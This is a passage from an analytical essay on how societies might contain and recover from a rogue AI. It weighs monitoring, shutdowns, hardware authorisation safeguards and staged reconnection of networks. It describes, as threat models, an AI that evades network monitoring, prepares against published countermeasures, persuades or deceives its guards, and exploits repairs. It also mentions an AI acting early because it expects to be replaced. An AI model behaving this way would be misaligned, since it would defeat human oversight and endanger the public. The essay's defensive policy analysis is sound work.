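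Combination therapy suggests using several independent methods at once, so that a check of hardware or electricity use still catches a copy that escapes network monitoring. Another idea resembles the argument for lighter drug treatment, in which ordinary parasites hold back resistant ones by competing with them. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher whom Gruetzemacher cites, has proposed "digital vermin", simple programs that would spread through computers and use up the resources a rogue AI needs. Vermeer is unsure that they could compete.

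The comparison with malaria holds only if the hazard cannot plan ahead. An AI could read about a reserve countermeasure in a published plan and prepare for it. Some of the plan would have to stay secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it would work. A contained AI might also persuade or deceive the staff who guard it. There is also no safe number of remaining copies, because a single copy with enough chips can produce thousands.

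The financial problem is the same as for malaria. Three-quarters or more of the cost could fall in years when nothing happens, and governments tend to cut such spending first.

Endemic control fits better when the hazard is a steady supply of smaller incidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a lasting feature of economic life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson therefore advises firms and countries to maximize the benefits of AI minus the cost of incidents, and he thinks a country that adopts AI later but copes better with accidents could overtake an earlier adopter. The incidents he considers cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and all fall well short of a national catastrophe. His advice is sensible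 at that scale, but it does not apply to an AI that could disable the systems a country would use to recover.

### Rebuilding while the AI can still do damage

If the AI is disrupting power, water or payments, recovery resembles Ukraine's winters under Russian bombing, with repair and defence competing for the same engineers. Ukraine has managed partly because it gets transformers and spare parts from countries that Russia is not bombing. An AI that had spread worldwide might leave no unaffected country to supply them. Recovery would then have to rely on equipment that works by hand, paper records and stored spare parts.

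Russia can use each missile only once, but an AI that finds a way into one model of control system can use it on every identical system with almost no extra effort. Ukraine gains by spreading its power generation over many small units. Against an AI, using different kinds of units would matter more, because a thousand identical ones could fail together.

Clear-hold-build is the better guide to the order in which to reconnect networks. Technicians would clean one network, keep watch over it, and only then let people depend on it again. Gruetzemacher's proposal that systems restart in a limited "safe mode" until somebody has verified that they are clean resembles the middle stage. The number of people available sets the limit, as it did in Afghanistan, where commanders got into trouble when they cleared more districts than they could hold. If each reconnected site needs three people to watch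 it, a staff of 600 can hold 200 sites, however many more they could clean.

They also filled the gaps with local militias, and some of them preyed on the villagers. Vermeer has proposed a "hunter/killer" AI to track down the rogue one. Gruetzemacher thinks it might need to be as free of constraints as its target, which raises the same problem as the militias, because somebody would have to control the hunter afterwards.

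Two assumptions of counterinsurgency fail when the opponent is an AI. The first is that residents know the insurgents and can give soldiers information about them, but a hospital's staff might have no idea what is running on its computers. The second is that opponents will change sides when they have a reason to, as leaders in Anbar did. Nobody knows what terms a misaligned AI would accept or whether it would keep them.

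In Somalia's protracted crisis, agencies had no government to hand over to. Similarly, no one would be in charge of the whole response to an AI running in many countries. Gruetzemacher concedes that no single nation could manage a serious incident of this kind without cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty. Agencies would have to do relief and rebuilding at the same time, in whatever mixture each area allowed, because people could run out of food before a worldwide all-clear.

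An emergency shutdown of power and industry would have effects much like those of the nuclear attacks that Cold War economists studied, and Winter's race between stocks and production would begin the day the power went off. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food supplies first, then medicines and power. He adds that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people can survive it. He doubts existing government plans because of the record of continuity-of-government programmes. Players in the Smith and colleagues exercise similarly prioritised faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

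### Repairs that the hazard can use

If an AI runs on the systems that crews are restoring, it can benefit from their work. The closest precedent is armed groups capturing aid. In Somalia, withdrawing food aid did more harm than losing part of it, and agencies later sent much of their help as cash.

The equivalent for an AI is to first restore the systems that people need and the AI cannot use. Suppose a country's systems divide into two equal halves. The AI runs on one half, made up of data centres and networks. The other half is food, clinics and hand-operated water supplies. Crews restore 25% of lost function a month, and the AI's damage rate is 0.75 times the working share of the half it runs on.

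| Policy | Data centres and networks | Food, clinics, water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything equally | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Hold data centres and networks at 10% | 10% | 77% | 43% |

Both policies give the same total function, but under the second, the services that keep people alive work at 77% instead of 43%. An official judged on total function would have no reason to prefer it. Real services are harder to separate, since clinics need electricity and many water pumps need networked controls. A country could get closer to the second row if engineers modified more of these clinics and pumps beforehand to run by hand or on a local generator.

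Data centre owners would lose money under that policy and would press for reopening, as merchants in Sudan pressed for an early end to relief. A misaligned AI could also help with repairs. Militias had an interest in keeping supplies coming but rarely drove the trucks, whereas an AI might restore power to a data centre faster than any human crew, and grateful residents would have little reason to question its motives.

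### Whether people would get the chance

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that planning of this kind is mostly pointless against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the book's website, they write that once a rogue superintelligence exists, "humanity has essentially already lost". They argue that such an AI would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment, so any AI disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

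Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that a means of repair helps only as long as the fault does not reach it. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio so that engineers could fix faults from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA lost contact permanently. Repair crews are vulnerable in the same way if they depend on the system they are repairing.

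Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with merely human abilities could be dangerous if they came to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

RAND researchers take the opposing view in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a response to the book. They propose that reliable, though not perfect, safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible because science and engineering place limits on any intelligence. Gruetzemacher builds on related RAND work and suggests examples of such safeguards. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment that people control, with the check built into the hardware. Power stations could have shutdown switches that only a person on site can operate, and two people would have to be present to restart them. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods,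 such as persuading guards, and each attempt would risk failure or discovery.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that hardening, if it worked, would protect against a misaligned AI and also against a superintelligence obeying a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to take over. Even models that anyone can download would no longer threaten human survival. A claim this broad needs strong evidence, and so far the evidence is mainly arguments about what engineers could build.

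Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that there is a single point of no return. The book compares AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a greater reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not support this picture, and that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. Yudkowsky's essay answers arguments of this kind with the example of 1940, when French soldiers had many chances to learn from clashes with German ones but France had only one chance to get the whole war right.

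The two sides disagree more about when people would have to prepare than about recovery. The safeguards Gruetzemacher describes have to be in place before the AI gains access to the systems they protect, and few are. In the RAND exercises, players thought the government had little ability to switch off vulnerable machines. So the pessimists are probably right about a far more capable AI that attacked today's infrastructure after spending months preparing. The case for recovery is much stronger for weaker systems, and both sides expect people could survive some disasters. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were far below the level that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

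An AI that left people able to rebuild would probably be a weaker one, but it could also be a strong one that acted before it was ready. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might act early and take large risks. Survivors could not easily tell which kind it was, so they would still have reason to keep restrictions in place after a quiet year.

Clarke's objection to nuclear plans also applies, since leaders who believe that a country can recover from a rogue AI may take greater risks in building AI. Stocks of food and hand-operated pumps add little to this danger, because they are useful in any disaster and nobody would mistake them for a way to control an AI, but promises to neutralise a hostile superintelligence add much more.

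Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a disaster they survived. They imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon that kills much of the population. The AI companies then argue that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. New Orleans responded to its floods in a similar way, by building higher levees.
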